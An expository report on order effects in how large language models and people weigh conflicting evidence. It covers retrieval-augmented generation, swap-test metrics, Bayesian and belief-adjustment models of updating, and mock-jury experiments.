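# Order effects in how language models weigh conflicting evidence

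## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a change in a conclusion caused only by presenting the same evidence in a different order. Psychologists have studied order effects in people since at least the 1960s, and researchers now find them in large language models. They matter most when a model has to answer from documents that disagree, because the order of the documents, which the user seldom sees, can then affect the answer.

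In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave two web pages to Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it to answer YES or NO to the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?" On one page, the writer told people with poor cholesterol numbers that working out "should be a key part of your get-healthy strategy". The other contained the sentence "Exercise itself doesn't directly lower cholesterol". The model answered YES when the page recommending exercise came first and NO when it came second. In both cases, the model assigned a probability of practically 100 percent to its answer.

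The question and both pages come from *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of 920 health questions, each with a scientifically supported answer and two documents that support opposite answers. Such a pair is conflicting evidence, meaning sources in the same prompt that support incompatible answers to one question. Han and colleagues also asked the exercise question without either page, and the model answered YES, again with near certainty. That answer reflects the model's stored knowledge, which is what it would answer from its training alone. So when the misleading page came first, the model gave the wrong answer even though its stored knowledge and the other page both supported the right one.

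An order effect is called a primacy effect when evidence has more influence because it comes earlier, as in the cholesterol case, and a recency effect when evidence has more influence because it comes later. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021), a paper on the theory of belief revision, defines both terms the same way.

### How documents get their order

Contradictory documents usually enter a prompt through a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system rather than by hand. The system fetches documents and puts them in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Usually, a retriever finds candidate documents in a large collection, a reranker scores them again and reorders them, and a generator, the language model itself, writes the answer. In the pipelines built for *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues,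 2025), the reranker reordered the first 25 results, and the best 5 or 10 passages went into the prompt.

A prompt is a single string of text, so its passages must appear in some order, even if the designer never thought about it. The common default is to order them by relevance ranking. The standard set-up in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cuts documents into chunks of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and orders them from most to least similar to the question. A variant uses the same chunks but restores their order in the original document. Other designers reverse the ranking to put the best passage right next to the question.

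The order of documents can affect accuracy separately from which documents are chosen. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the selected documents improved accuracy more in their initial order than when sorted by score.

None of these sorting rules measures truth. A retriever looks for passages that resemble the question, and such a passage can still mislead the reader. Cuconasu and colleagues tested retrievers that compare meanings, not just words. For over 60 percent of questions, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage, which is one that lacks the answer but is very likely to make the model give one anyway. The better retrievers returned a larger number of harmful distractors.

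### Position, date and option order

Researchers use "recency bias" and "position bias" to mean several different things. This report covers the effect of where evidence appears in the prompt, which is easy to confuse with two related effects.

A model's preference for newer dates can be mistaken for an order effect. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant to a query, and asked which was more relevant. They then dated the passage the model had preferred 1 January 1980 and the other 1 January 2025, kept the order the same, and asked again. The preference reversed in up to 25 percent of pairs on average. The researchers call this recency bias, but it is a tendency to trust a source because it has a newer date, regardless of its position. When the newer passage also comes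 first, the model may favor it for both its date and its position (primacy), so an experiment that lets both vary cannot determine which caused the preference.

Order effects also occur with the answer options in a multiple-choice test. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 exam questions and counted how often the chosen answer changed in at least one rotation. It changed on 20 percent of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are large, but they measure the effect of reordering candidate answers, not the evidence for them, and a model may simply favour the letter A. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, make the same distinction between an option's place in a list of choices and a text's place in the input. Their results also give reason not to assume that an effect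 found in one setting will have the same direction in the other. When models compared two job applicants or two wall colours, they tended to pick the first if both were good and the second if both were poor.

### Why order should not matter, and when it may

To call an order effect a fault, one needs a standard. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, writes in terms of odds. For two rival answers A and B and a piece of evidence S,

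$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(B\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that exercise lowers cholesterol, and then reads two pages. The supporting page is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The opposing page is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is false, so its ratio is 1/4. Reading the supporting page first takes the odds to 4 to 1 (80 percent), and the opposing page brings them back to 1 to 1. In the other order, the odds go to 1 to 4 (20 percent) and then back to 1 to 1. The order changes the reader's opinion halfway through but not at the end, because multiplying the odds by 4 and by 1/4 gives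 the same result in either order.

The example assumes that the pages are independent, which they would not be if one writer had copied the other. A copy adds little evidence, so the reader would have to calculate the second ratio given the first page. The product of the two ratios would still be the same whichever page the reader saw first.

Philosophers reach the same standard by a different argument. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine someone reading two newspaper columns about an election and argue that the order should not matter, because the total information is the same. Some sensible-looking methods fail this test. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, describes a person who splits the difference with everyone she meets. If she starts at 50 percent and meets someone at 10 percent and then someone at 90 percent, she ends at 60 percent. If she meets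 them in the other order, she ends at 40 percent. The method produces a recency effect because the last opinion counts for half of the result and the one before it for a quarter. A well-known 1992 model of human belief updating also revises an opinion step by step. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that pretrained language models do not in general meet the Bayesian standard, even on data whose order carries no information.

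Order should sometimes count. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) points out that Bayesian updating ignores order only because one result does not revise the other or make it obsolete. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (2007) gives the rule that information should be processed in sequence when the new supersedes the old, and all together when both remain valid. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an organisation that revises its policies and product specifications over the years, so a newly uploaded version may contradict one already in the collection. If the files are in order of issue, a reader should follow the later one. But a revision that names the version it replaces should be followed wherever it appears, because its text already shows which is newer.

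A list ranked by reliability is another such case, since a place near the top is evidence. One could defend a model's primacy effect on the grounds that it may have learned in training that first results tend to be better. That might justify slightly favoring the first document when the documents are evenly matched. It is much harder to justify the cholesterol case this way, because nothing in the prompt suggested a ranking and the model went from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the opposite.

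### The swap test

The basic way to measure an order effect is the swap test, in which a model answers the same question twice, with the same documents in reversed order the second time. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the two orders, for instance with the correct document first and with it last. Only the accuracy gap requires knowing the correct answers.

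The two can differ greatly. Here are invented counts for two models, each tested on 100 yes/no questions, with one correct and one incorrect page for each question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 55 | 69 |
| Right only with the correct page first | 16 | 2 |
| Right only with the correct page last | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 15 | 29 |
| Accuracy, correct page first | 71% | 71% |
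| Accuracy, correct page last | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Flip rate | 30% | 2% |

The two models have the same accuracy, and changing the order barely affects it for either. Yet Model A changes its answer on 30 questions out of 100. Sixteen of those flips move its accuracy in one direction and 14 in the other, so they mostly cancel out and leave a difference of only two percentage points. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that, on multiple-choice tests, the accuracies under two orders differ by at most the flip rate. A large gap therefore means that many answers flip, but a small gap can occur whether few or many do.

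On yes/no questions like these, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the flip rate and the gap together show the direction of the flips. Half their sum is the share of questions on which the model's answer matched whichever page came first, and half their difference is the share on which it matched whichever came last. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 had nearly the same flip rate, 25.1 and 25.2 percent, but gaps of 9.0 and 19.3 points. Llama's answers therefore matched the first page on about 17 percent of questions and the last on about 8 percent, while for Phi-4 the shares were about 22 and 3 percent. Because Llama shows primacy on some questions and recency on others, saying that it "favours the earlier source" describes only its net tendency. Benjamin makes a similar point about experiments on people, that reversing a sequence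 can show only which of the two effects dominates.

Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in five ways, including ranked, inverted and shuffled. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B stayed between 68.5 and 71.7 percent, and no arrangement did significantly better than shuffling. They attribute this to favoured positions helping misleading passages as well as useful ones, and conclude that position has only a marginal impact in realistic systems. That seems right for average accuracy. But they did not count flips, and many individual answers can change while accuracy stays stable. Those changes matter when someone plants a false page to change the answer to one particular question.

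The flip rate also has limitations. The 29 questions that Model B gets wrong in both orders never flip, and a model that ignored its documents and answered from stored knowledge would have a flip rate of zero. Five passages can be arranged in 120 orders, and an answer that stays the same under reversal may change under another order, so a two-order flip rate is a lower bound on sensitivity to order. For the same reason, the rates that Hanna and Feng counted over all rotations are not directly comparable with those from a single swap. Some flips may be noise, since Yin and colleagues saw occasional changes in repeated answers even at the setting that should make a model's output deterministic. A careful experimenter therefore repeats the same order as well as reversing it, or reads the probabilities directly.

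A flip can be reasonable when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Bayesian reader in the example above ended at even odds, so if forced to say YES or NO, it could pick either answer. Yin and colleagues call this tie-breaking and contrast it with distortion, in which order overturns a preference that the model otherwise has. The model's confidence can help distinguish the two. A reader who is breaking a tie should be about 50 percent sure in either order, but Qwen3-8B was almost completely sure both times when asked about exercise and cholesterol.

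## The belief-adjustment model of 1992

A Bayesian would reach the same odds after reading two conflicting pages in either order, but people often do not. By the 1980s, some psychology experiments had shown primacy and others recency. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, psychologists at the University of Chicago, tried to explain the disagreement in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their belief-adjustment model predicts which effect will occur from features of the task: how complex the evidence is, how many pieces there are, whether they conflict, and when the person has to give a judgment.

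Response mode refers to how often the experimenter asks for a judgment. In a step-by-step response, the experimenter asks after each piece of evidence. In an end-of-sequence response, the experimenter asks only once, after the person has seen all the evidence. A language model that receives several documents and writes one answer gives an end-of-sequence response. Researchers have since tested Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions on both mock jurors and language models.

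### The updating rule

The step-by-step version of the model is a single equation:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

$S_k$ is the strength of a person's belief after $k$ pieces of evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The anchor, $S_{k-1}$, is the strength of that belief before the latest piece, $x_k$. The person rates this piece as $s(x_k)$ and compares the rating with a reference point, $R$. The weight of the adjustment, $w_k$, is between 0 and 1.

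The reference point $R$ depends on the kind of task. In an evaluation task, the person judges whether each piece of evidence supports or opposes a claim. Ratings run from −1 to +1 and $R$ is 0, so supporting evidence always raises the belief and opposing evidence always lowers it. In an estimation task, the person places something, such as the quality of a job applicant, on a scale. Ratings run from 0 to 1 and $R$ is the current belief, so each new piece of evidence moves the belief part of the way towards that piece's rating, as in a running average. A mildly favourable reference letter would raise a low opinion of the applicant in either kind of task, but it would lower a very high opinion only in an estimation task.

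The weight depends on the current belief as well:

$$w_k = \begin{cases}\alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k)\le R\\[2pt] \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k)>R\end{cases}$$

Under the contrast assumption, the weight of negative evidence is proportional to the current belief, and the weight of positive evidence is proportional to the distance from certainty. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a surprise effect, in which bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news raises it less. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, likewise write that the same disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor, or current belief, is larger.

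The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence, respectively. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) object that these constants are only names for individual differences that nobody can identify.

### Why conflicting evidence produces recency

Suppose a reader evaluates the claim that exercise lowers cholesterol, starting with a belief of 0.5. The reader rates the supporting page +0.6 and the opposing page −0.6, and both sensitivities are 1.

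| Order | After the first page | After the second page |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting page first | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Opposing page first | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

After one page, this reader is at 80 or 20 percent, the same as the Bayesian reader with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. If both are at 80 percent and the second page contradicts the first, the Bayesian drops 30 points to 50 percent, while the belief-adjustment reader drops 48 points to 32 percent and so doubts a claim on which the evidence is evenly balanced.

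The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Let $p$ be the strength of the positive page and $n$ the strength of the negative one, each already multiplied by the reader's sensitivity. The positive page turns a belief $S$ into $S+p(1-S)$, which is the same as $p+(1-p)S$. The negative page turns $S$ into $(1-n)S$. From a starting belief $S_0$, the two orders therefore end at

$$\text{positive first: } (1-n)\,[\,p+(1-p)S_0\,]$$

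$$\text{negative first: } p+(1-p)(1-n)S_0$$

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves $p-(1-n)p = pn$. The starting belief cancels, so the gap is just the product of the two strengths. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Since $pn$ cannot be negative, this form of the model can produce recency from two conflicting pieces of evidence but never primacy.

In an evaluation task, the order of the evidence has no effect under the model if all of it points the same way. A positive piece of strength $p$ multiplies the distance to certainty by $1-p$, so two of them leave a distance of $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-S_0)$, which is the same in either order. A negative piece instead multiplies the belief itself by one minus its strength, so order doesn't matter there either.

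In estimation tasks, by contrast, order affects the final belief even when both pieces of evidence are rated above the starting belief. Starting from a belief of 0.5, with both sensitivities at 1, pieces rated 0.6 and then 0.9 bring the belief to 0.71, while the reverse order brings it to 0.63. The weaker piece raises the belief when it comes first, but lowers it when it comes second because the belief is by then above 0.6.

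### One judgment at the end

A person who waits until the end can combine the evidence first and adjust only once:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[\,s(x_1,\dots,x_k) - R\,]$$

Here $s(x_1,\dots,x_k)$ is a single impression of all the pieces, perhaps a weighted average. Because the belief does not move between pieces, no contrast can build up. If every piece counted equally, order would not matter. Primacy appears when early pieces count for more. Suppose the first page gets three quarters of the weight and the second a quarter. With the supporting page first, the impression is +0.3 and the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.65. With the opposing page first, the impression is −0.3 and the belief falls to 0.35.

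People asked for a judgment only at the end may still revise their opinion along the way, so the response mode does not determine how they process the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this when the pieces of evidence were too complex or too numerous to hold in mind together. The step-by-step rule would then apply, and the model would predict recency.

Hogarth and Einhorn also assumed that people become less sensitive to new evidence as a long series goes on, which favours the early pieces. This can reverse the order effect in the two-page example. If the reader is only half as sensitive to the second page as to the first, the belief ends at 0.56 when the supporting page comes first and 0.44 when it comes second, which is primacy. The effect changes from recency to primacy when sensitivity to the second page drops below 62.5 percent of its initial value. Hogarth and Einhorn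 counted up to about a dozen pieces as a short series and 17 or more as a long one.

Together, these assumptions predict when order effects occur in evaluation tasks. For consistent evidence, an order effect means that the final judgment depends on whether the stronger piece comes first or last.

| Evidence | Series | Task | Step-by-step response | End-of-sequence response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
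| Mixed | Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed | Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Consistent | Short | Simple | No effect | Primacy |
| Consistent | Short | Complex | No effect | No effect |
| Mixed | Long | Either | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |
| Consistent | Long | Either | Primacy | Primacy |

### Tests with step-by-step responses

Recency in short, mixed series has the most support. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable items about a company's internal controls, the procedures that should prevent accounting errors. Some read the favourable pair first and others the unfavourable pair. All of them revised their opinion after each item, and their judgments showed recency.

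Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, also found recency when the evidence was inconsistent. The effect grew with the difference in subjective value between the pieces of evidence, as the product $pn$ implies, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence. But the size of the order effect also depended on this difference when both pieces pointed the same way, where the evaluation rule predicts no effect.

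The participants may have been averaging, which would fit the model, since its estimation rule produces recency from consistent evidence. But allowing that explanation makes the theory harder to refute. The same problem applies to *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study in which people made a risky decision at each step of inflating a balloon. Its participants could have been evaluating or estimating, and they could have revised their beliefs step by step, combined the evidence at the end or switched between the two.

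An experiment with 315 physicians by Bergus and colleagues (1998) allows a closer check on the contrast assumption. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives the average estimates. From a patient's complaint alone, the physicians put the chance of an infection at 67 percent. Those who next read the history and physical examination raised their estimate to 78 percent, then lowered it to 51 percent after reading the laboratory results. Those who read the laboratory results first lowered their estimate to 44 percent, then raised it to 59 percent after reading the history and physical examination. The final estimates differ by 8 points, which is a recency effect.

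According to the contrast assumption, negative evidence should reduce belief by the same fraction whatever its current level. This fits the laboratory results very well: they removed 23 points out of 67 (34 percent) when they came first and 27 out of 78 (35 percent) when they came second. Positive evidence should close the same fraction of the distance to certainty, but the fit is poorer. The history and examination closed 33 percent of that distance when they came first and 27 percent when they came second. As a result, the gap between the two orders is smaller than the 11 points that the two first-step fractions imply. These figures are averages, however, and a rule can fit an average without describing any individual.

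Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, studied order effects in individuals. Participants tried to tell which of two decks a computer was drawing from, one with mostly blue cards and the other with mostly orange. They saw four draws and gave a probability after each. All the earlier draws stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect. Each participant saw the same mix of cards in several orders. The experiment had four versions, with 60 participants in each.

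Sarnoff found that order had a substantial average effect. When six cards in ten matched the deck's main colour, belief in a deck was 8.2 points lower after one card for it and then one against it than after the reverse order. With two cards for and one against, belief was 9 points lower when the card against came last than when it came earlier.

But only a quarter to a third of the participants showed any order dependence. In that minority, a conflicting card at the end lowered the reported probability by 25 to 57 points, often so far that the person favoured the deck that the cards as a whole made less likely. Most of the others showed no order effect in almost all comparisons.

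The shape of the effect does not match the belief-adjustment rule either. A card of this kind should move a Bayesian from 50 to 60 percent, which corresponds to a strength of 0.2 in the rule. With that strength for both colours, the rule predicts that the final belief rises fairly steadily as the conflicting card moves earlier, from 54.4 percent when it comes third to 58.4 when it comes second and 61.6 when it comes first. Sarnoff instead found the 9-point drop when the conflicting card came third and a difference of only 0.2 points between the other two positions. People who overreacted to a conflicting card corrected themselves as soon as they saw another card.

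Sarnoff also tested the step-by-step rule's basic assumption that a person carries forward only the current belief. If that were so, someone who had reached 70 percent after several draws would react to the next card exactly as if the experimenter had announced a 70 percent chance. But even participants who showed no order effect gave more extreme probabilities in the sequences than in the matched one-card problems, by as much as 15 points. Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would not fix the model, because the comparison does not depend on any particular formula. Sarnoff's explanation is that people look at the set of draws as a whole.

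### Tests with one judgment at the end

The prediction of primacy in end-of-sequence responses has found less support. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) gave family physicians a case of a patient with past lung cancer, a new, temporary neurological disturbance, and a normal brain scan. The physicians estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They thought the attack less likely when the history of cancer came at the end of the case than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared whether the physicians gave one judgment at the end or one after each piece of information, and their experience made no difference.

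The model predicts primacy for a single final judgment only when the task is simple. For complex tasks, it predicts recency in both response modes, which is what Chapman and colleagues found. They conclude that their results contradict the model, but that follows only if the physicians' task was simple. Three findings in the physicians' own field look more like a simple task than a complex one, so the objection to the model has some force. Neither side can settle the matter without a measure of complexity that does not depend on the outcome.

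Accounting researchers have used the model more than researchers in most other fields. In *Belief Revision in Accounting*, Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) reviewed its applications in auditing, tax and financial accounting and found mixed results. Most of the studies varied one factor at a time and did not consider how the factors interact. This is a serious gap because the model's predictions for response mode change with complexity, length and the kind of evidence.

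Hastie and Park, as cited by Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), link the timing of judgment to the opposite order effects. They argue that judgments people form as information arrives tend towards primacy, while judgments they make from memory tend towards recency. Their distinction is not quite the same as the belief-adjustment model's, since a person can form an opinion while reading without reporting it until the end. Still, knowing when someone gave an answer is not enough to predict whether earlier or later evidence had more influence.

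### Rival explanations

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep an opinion even after the evidence for it has been discredited. It suggests primacy, because the first piece of evidence forms an opinion that later pieces have to overcome. In *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, Morton (1993) tried to combine belief perseverance with the contrast effect by adding confidence to Hogarth and Einhorn's formula. The revised formula predicts recency in people who are unsure, because they overreact to contrast, and primacy in people who are sure, because they persevere in their opinion.

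Morton tested this on 50 accounting students and 85 experienced auditors, using short and long series of evidence that were half favourable and half unfavourable. The predictions held for the students but not for the auditors. The auditor groups that showed an order effect showed recency, although perseverance was predicted to be strongest among the most experienced people.

The link between perseverance and primacy is also weaker than it sounds, because a bias towards what one already believes is not enough by itself to produce primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) models mathematically how a person with confirmation bias responds to other people's opinions. When the person hears two opinions in turn, their final opinion lies closer to the second. Primacy occurs only in what the paper calls the boomerang regime, where attempts at persuasion push a person the other way.

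Wang and colleagues also give confidence a central role, but expect it to remove order effects rather than reverse them. They had 140 students play the commander of a naval ship deciding whether an approaching aircraft was friendly. The students learned whether the aircraft was on a commercial air route and whether it had answered a warning. They rated their belief that it was friendly from 0 to 100 before seeing any evidence and again after each piece. Before training, their final rating averaged 41.9 when the favourable piece came first and 50.8 when it came last. This difference disappeared over four blocks of 36 practice trials with feedback. In the researchers' account, inexperienced people overreact to new evidence, and practice makes their reactions more realistic.

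Other experiments on nearly the same task count against that explanation. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), who also co-wrote the naval study, reported in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* that order effects remained after people had correctly learned most of the frequencies. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification, with feedback. Recency persisted and affected both their classifications and their stated beliefs. Practice may reduce recency under some conditions, but not reliably.

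A simpler rival keeps Bayes' rule and changes only the weight of the earlier belief. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* uses a weighted version of the rule, in which $\omega_1$ is the weight of the prior and $\omega_2$ the weight of the new evidence:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \omega_1\log(\text{old odds}) + \omega_2\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If $\omega_1$ is below 1, the person discounts the old odds at every step, so earlier evidence counts for less. With $\omega_1$ at 0.5 and $\omega_2$ at 1, the reader of the two cholesterol pages ends at 33 percent when the supporting page comes first and 67 percent when it comes second. These figures are almost the same as the belief-adjustment model's 0.32 and 0.68, but they require no contrast assumption. Giving too much or too little weight to the new evidence does not produce an order effect on its own.

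The two models make different predictions about consistent evidence. In the weighted rule, swapping two pieces changes the final log odds by $\omega_2(1-\omega_1)$ times the difference between their log likelihood ratios, whether or not the pieces agree. Tubbs and colleagues observed something close to this and could not reconcile it with the 1992 theory. Sarnoff's results are less favourable to the weighted rule. Participants who started with one deck more likely than the other kept giving weight to that fact as they saw more cards. Sarnoff therefore suggests that neglect of the prior may matter less in sequences than in one-off problems.

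*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* replaces the classical rule with the mathematics of quantum theory, but makes no claim about quantum processes in the brain. Its psychological premise is that a person cannot always consider all the evidence from a single point of view, as when a physician weighs a patient's history and laboratory results. The model treats a belief as a vector and each piece of evidence as a point of view, which the person can adopt only by rotating that vector. The order of the rotations can change the result. With the same number of parameters, the quantum model fitted data from a mock-jury experiment better than two earlier models of order effects.

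People may also interpret the same evidence differently depending on what came before it. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman reports that experienced Patriot air defence officers, tested in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas, reinterpreted the same information when it arrived in a different order. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest piece and recency when they could not. The evaluation form of the 1992 model cannot represent this reinterpretation, because it gives each piece of evidence a fixed rating and lets only its weight change with the reader's current belief.

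## Mock-jury experiments on the order of evidence

In a criminal trial, two sides present conflicting evidence, and the law decides who speaks last. Under the US federal rules, the prosecution closes first, the defence responds, and the prosecution then rebuts. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) contrasts this with German law, under which the defendant speaks last. If jurors give extra weight to what they hear last, the US rule makes conviction more likely.

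Psychologists study order effects with mock jurors, who read or watch a shortened case and judge whether the defendant is guilty. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) recounts that Lawson, in a 1968 review, was fairly confident that primacy effects influence jurors' decisions. More recent experiments have mostly found recency effects, but their results conflict on whether these depend on asking jurors for a judgment after each piece of evidence. For tasks as complex as a legal case, the 1992 belief-adjustment model predicts recency either way.

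### Judging item by item or set by set

For *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for murdering her two baby sons was overturned on appeal in 2003. Four items of evidence favoured the prosecution, including a claim that lack of oxygen had damaged a baby's brain hours before death, and four favoured the defence. Some participants read the prosecution's evidence first and the rest read the defence's first, but the order within each set stayed the same.

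The first experiment had 159 participants from an online panel. In the step-by-step group, 81 people received the items one at a time and gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after each. The other 78 read each set whole before giving their judgments. Qiao and Lagnado call this an end-of-sequence response, although it includes a judgment halfway through, which they needed for comparison with Bayes' rule.

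The step-by-step group put the probability of guilt at 67 percent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 percent when the defence's did, and their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Order made no significant difference to either measure among the people who read whole sets, contrary to the 1992 model's prediction for complex tasks.

In a second experiment, 93 participants judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. Their final estimates averaged 61 percent when the prosecution came last and 55 percent when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises only when people process the latest evidence one item at a time.

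The data support that conclusion only weakly. The reported averages and test statistic imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency, so there may still have been a moderate recency effect. The two response modes also differed in whether people saw the four items together or one at a time. Only people who saw them together could compare them before forming an opinion, so either the presentation or the number of judgments could explain the results.

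To compare participants' estimates with Bayes' rule, Qiao and Lagnado also asked them how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. The researchers used these two answers and each participant's previous estimate of guilt to calculate what that participant should have concluded at each stage after the first.

In the step-by-step group, participants' judgments did not differ significantly from those calculated with Bayes' rule at any stage in either order. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order if the ratings of the evidence stay the same, but the calculation used each participant's own ratings. If people followed the rule at every step and still ended 19 points apart, they must have rated the same evidence differently depending on when they read it. Small errors in one direction could also have added up unnoticed, because each calculation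 started from the participant's previous answer.

People who read whole sets showed no significant order effect, but they still departed from Bayes' rule when the defence came last. In the first experiment they put the probability of guilt at 50 percent, when their own ratings implied 63 percent. In the second they put it at 55 percent, when their ratings implied 70 percent.

### Recency in a single final judgment

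Engel and colleagues found recency in people who gave only one judgment, after all the evidence. In the case they used, a company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness placed the employee at the scene, and someone had seen a car of the same uncommon type as his there. In his favour, a witness saw him shortly after the theft in a place he could hardly have reached in time. Participants saw each piece of evidence once, on a computer screen, and could not go back to it.

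The first experiment, with 221 participants, compared presenting the incriminating evidence first with roughly alternating incriminating and exonerating evidence. Among people who gave only a final judgment, the estimated probability of guilt was about 12 points lower when the incriminating evidence came first. A second experiment, with 332 participants, added an order with the exonerating evidence first. Among people who gave only a final judgment, the estimate was about 15 points higher with this order than with the incriminating evidence first. Across all participants, the conviction rate differed by roughly 25 percentage points between these two orders.

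In both experiments, about half of the participants also had to say halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards. If people cling to their first opinion, stating it should produce primacy or at least weaken recency. The results for these participants in the second experiment, as fitted by Engel and colleagues' statistical model, show the opposite pattern:

| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Voted to convict |
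|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Alternating | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The group most inclined to convict halfway through was the least likely to convict at the end. Asking jurors which way they leaned did not significantly change the order effect. Engel and colleagues interpret the reversal in verdicts as jurors correcting for the one-sided evidence they had seen first, and call it comforting news for criminal policy. But the jurors overcorrected, since a correction of the right size would have brought the three groups to the same verdict.

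The two sets of experiments may disagree because Engel's participants saw each piece of evidence only once, while Qiao and Lagnado's could consider four items together. Background information may also matter. Engel and colleagues report that Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found recency whenever mock jurors assessed guilt after each piece of evidence. When the jurors assessed guilt only at the end, recency appeared only if they had received background information.

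Other experiments have varied the position of a single important piece of evidence. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave the incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) write in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* that the effect held whether or not the evidence was admissible, and may have arisen partly because jurors remembered the late evidence better.

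*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports several experiments that varied the position of strong and weak evidence. In the first two, fingerprints and a video confession were strong evidence against the defendant in a homicide trial, while DNA and an eyewitness were weak. In the next, the DNA was strong and the fingerprints weak. Participants convicted more often when the last piece was strong, so the result does not depend on participants especially trusting one kind of evidence. A further experiment, with a different trial and six pieces of evidence, was designed specifically to test for a primacy effect, but the result was again a recency effect.

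### How large the effect is, and whether it changes verdicts

In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022) expected primacy because they thought jurors would form a belief from the early evidence, feel uncomfortable when later evidence contradicted it, and play the later evidence down. They gave 407 law students a case in which someone had shot a taxi driver, followed by four pieces of evidence: an eyewitness identification, a hair comparison, shoeprints and camera footage. Each piece had an incriminating and an exonerating version, which people in earlier tests had found about equally strong.

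Students who read two incriminating pieces of evidence before two exonerating ones raised their estimate of guilt from 46 to 71 out of 100, then lowered it to 42. Those who read the exonerating pieces first lowered their estimate from 48 to 27, then raised it to 53. The final estimates differed by about 10 points, a recency effect. Given the changes that the first two pieces caused, the belief-adjustment rule predicts a gap of about 20 points, so the students overreacted to contradiction less than the rule implies.

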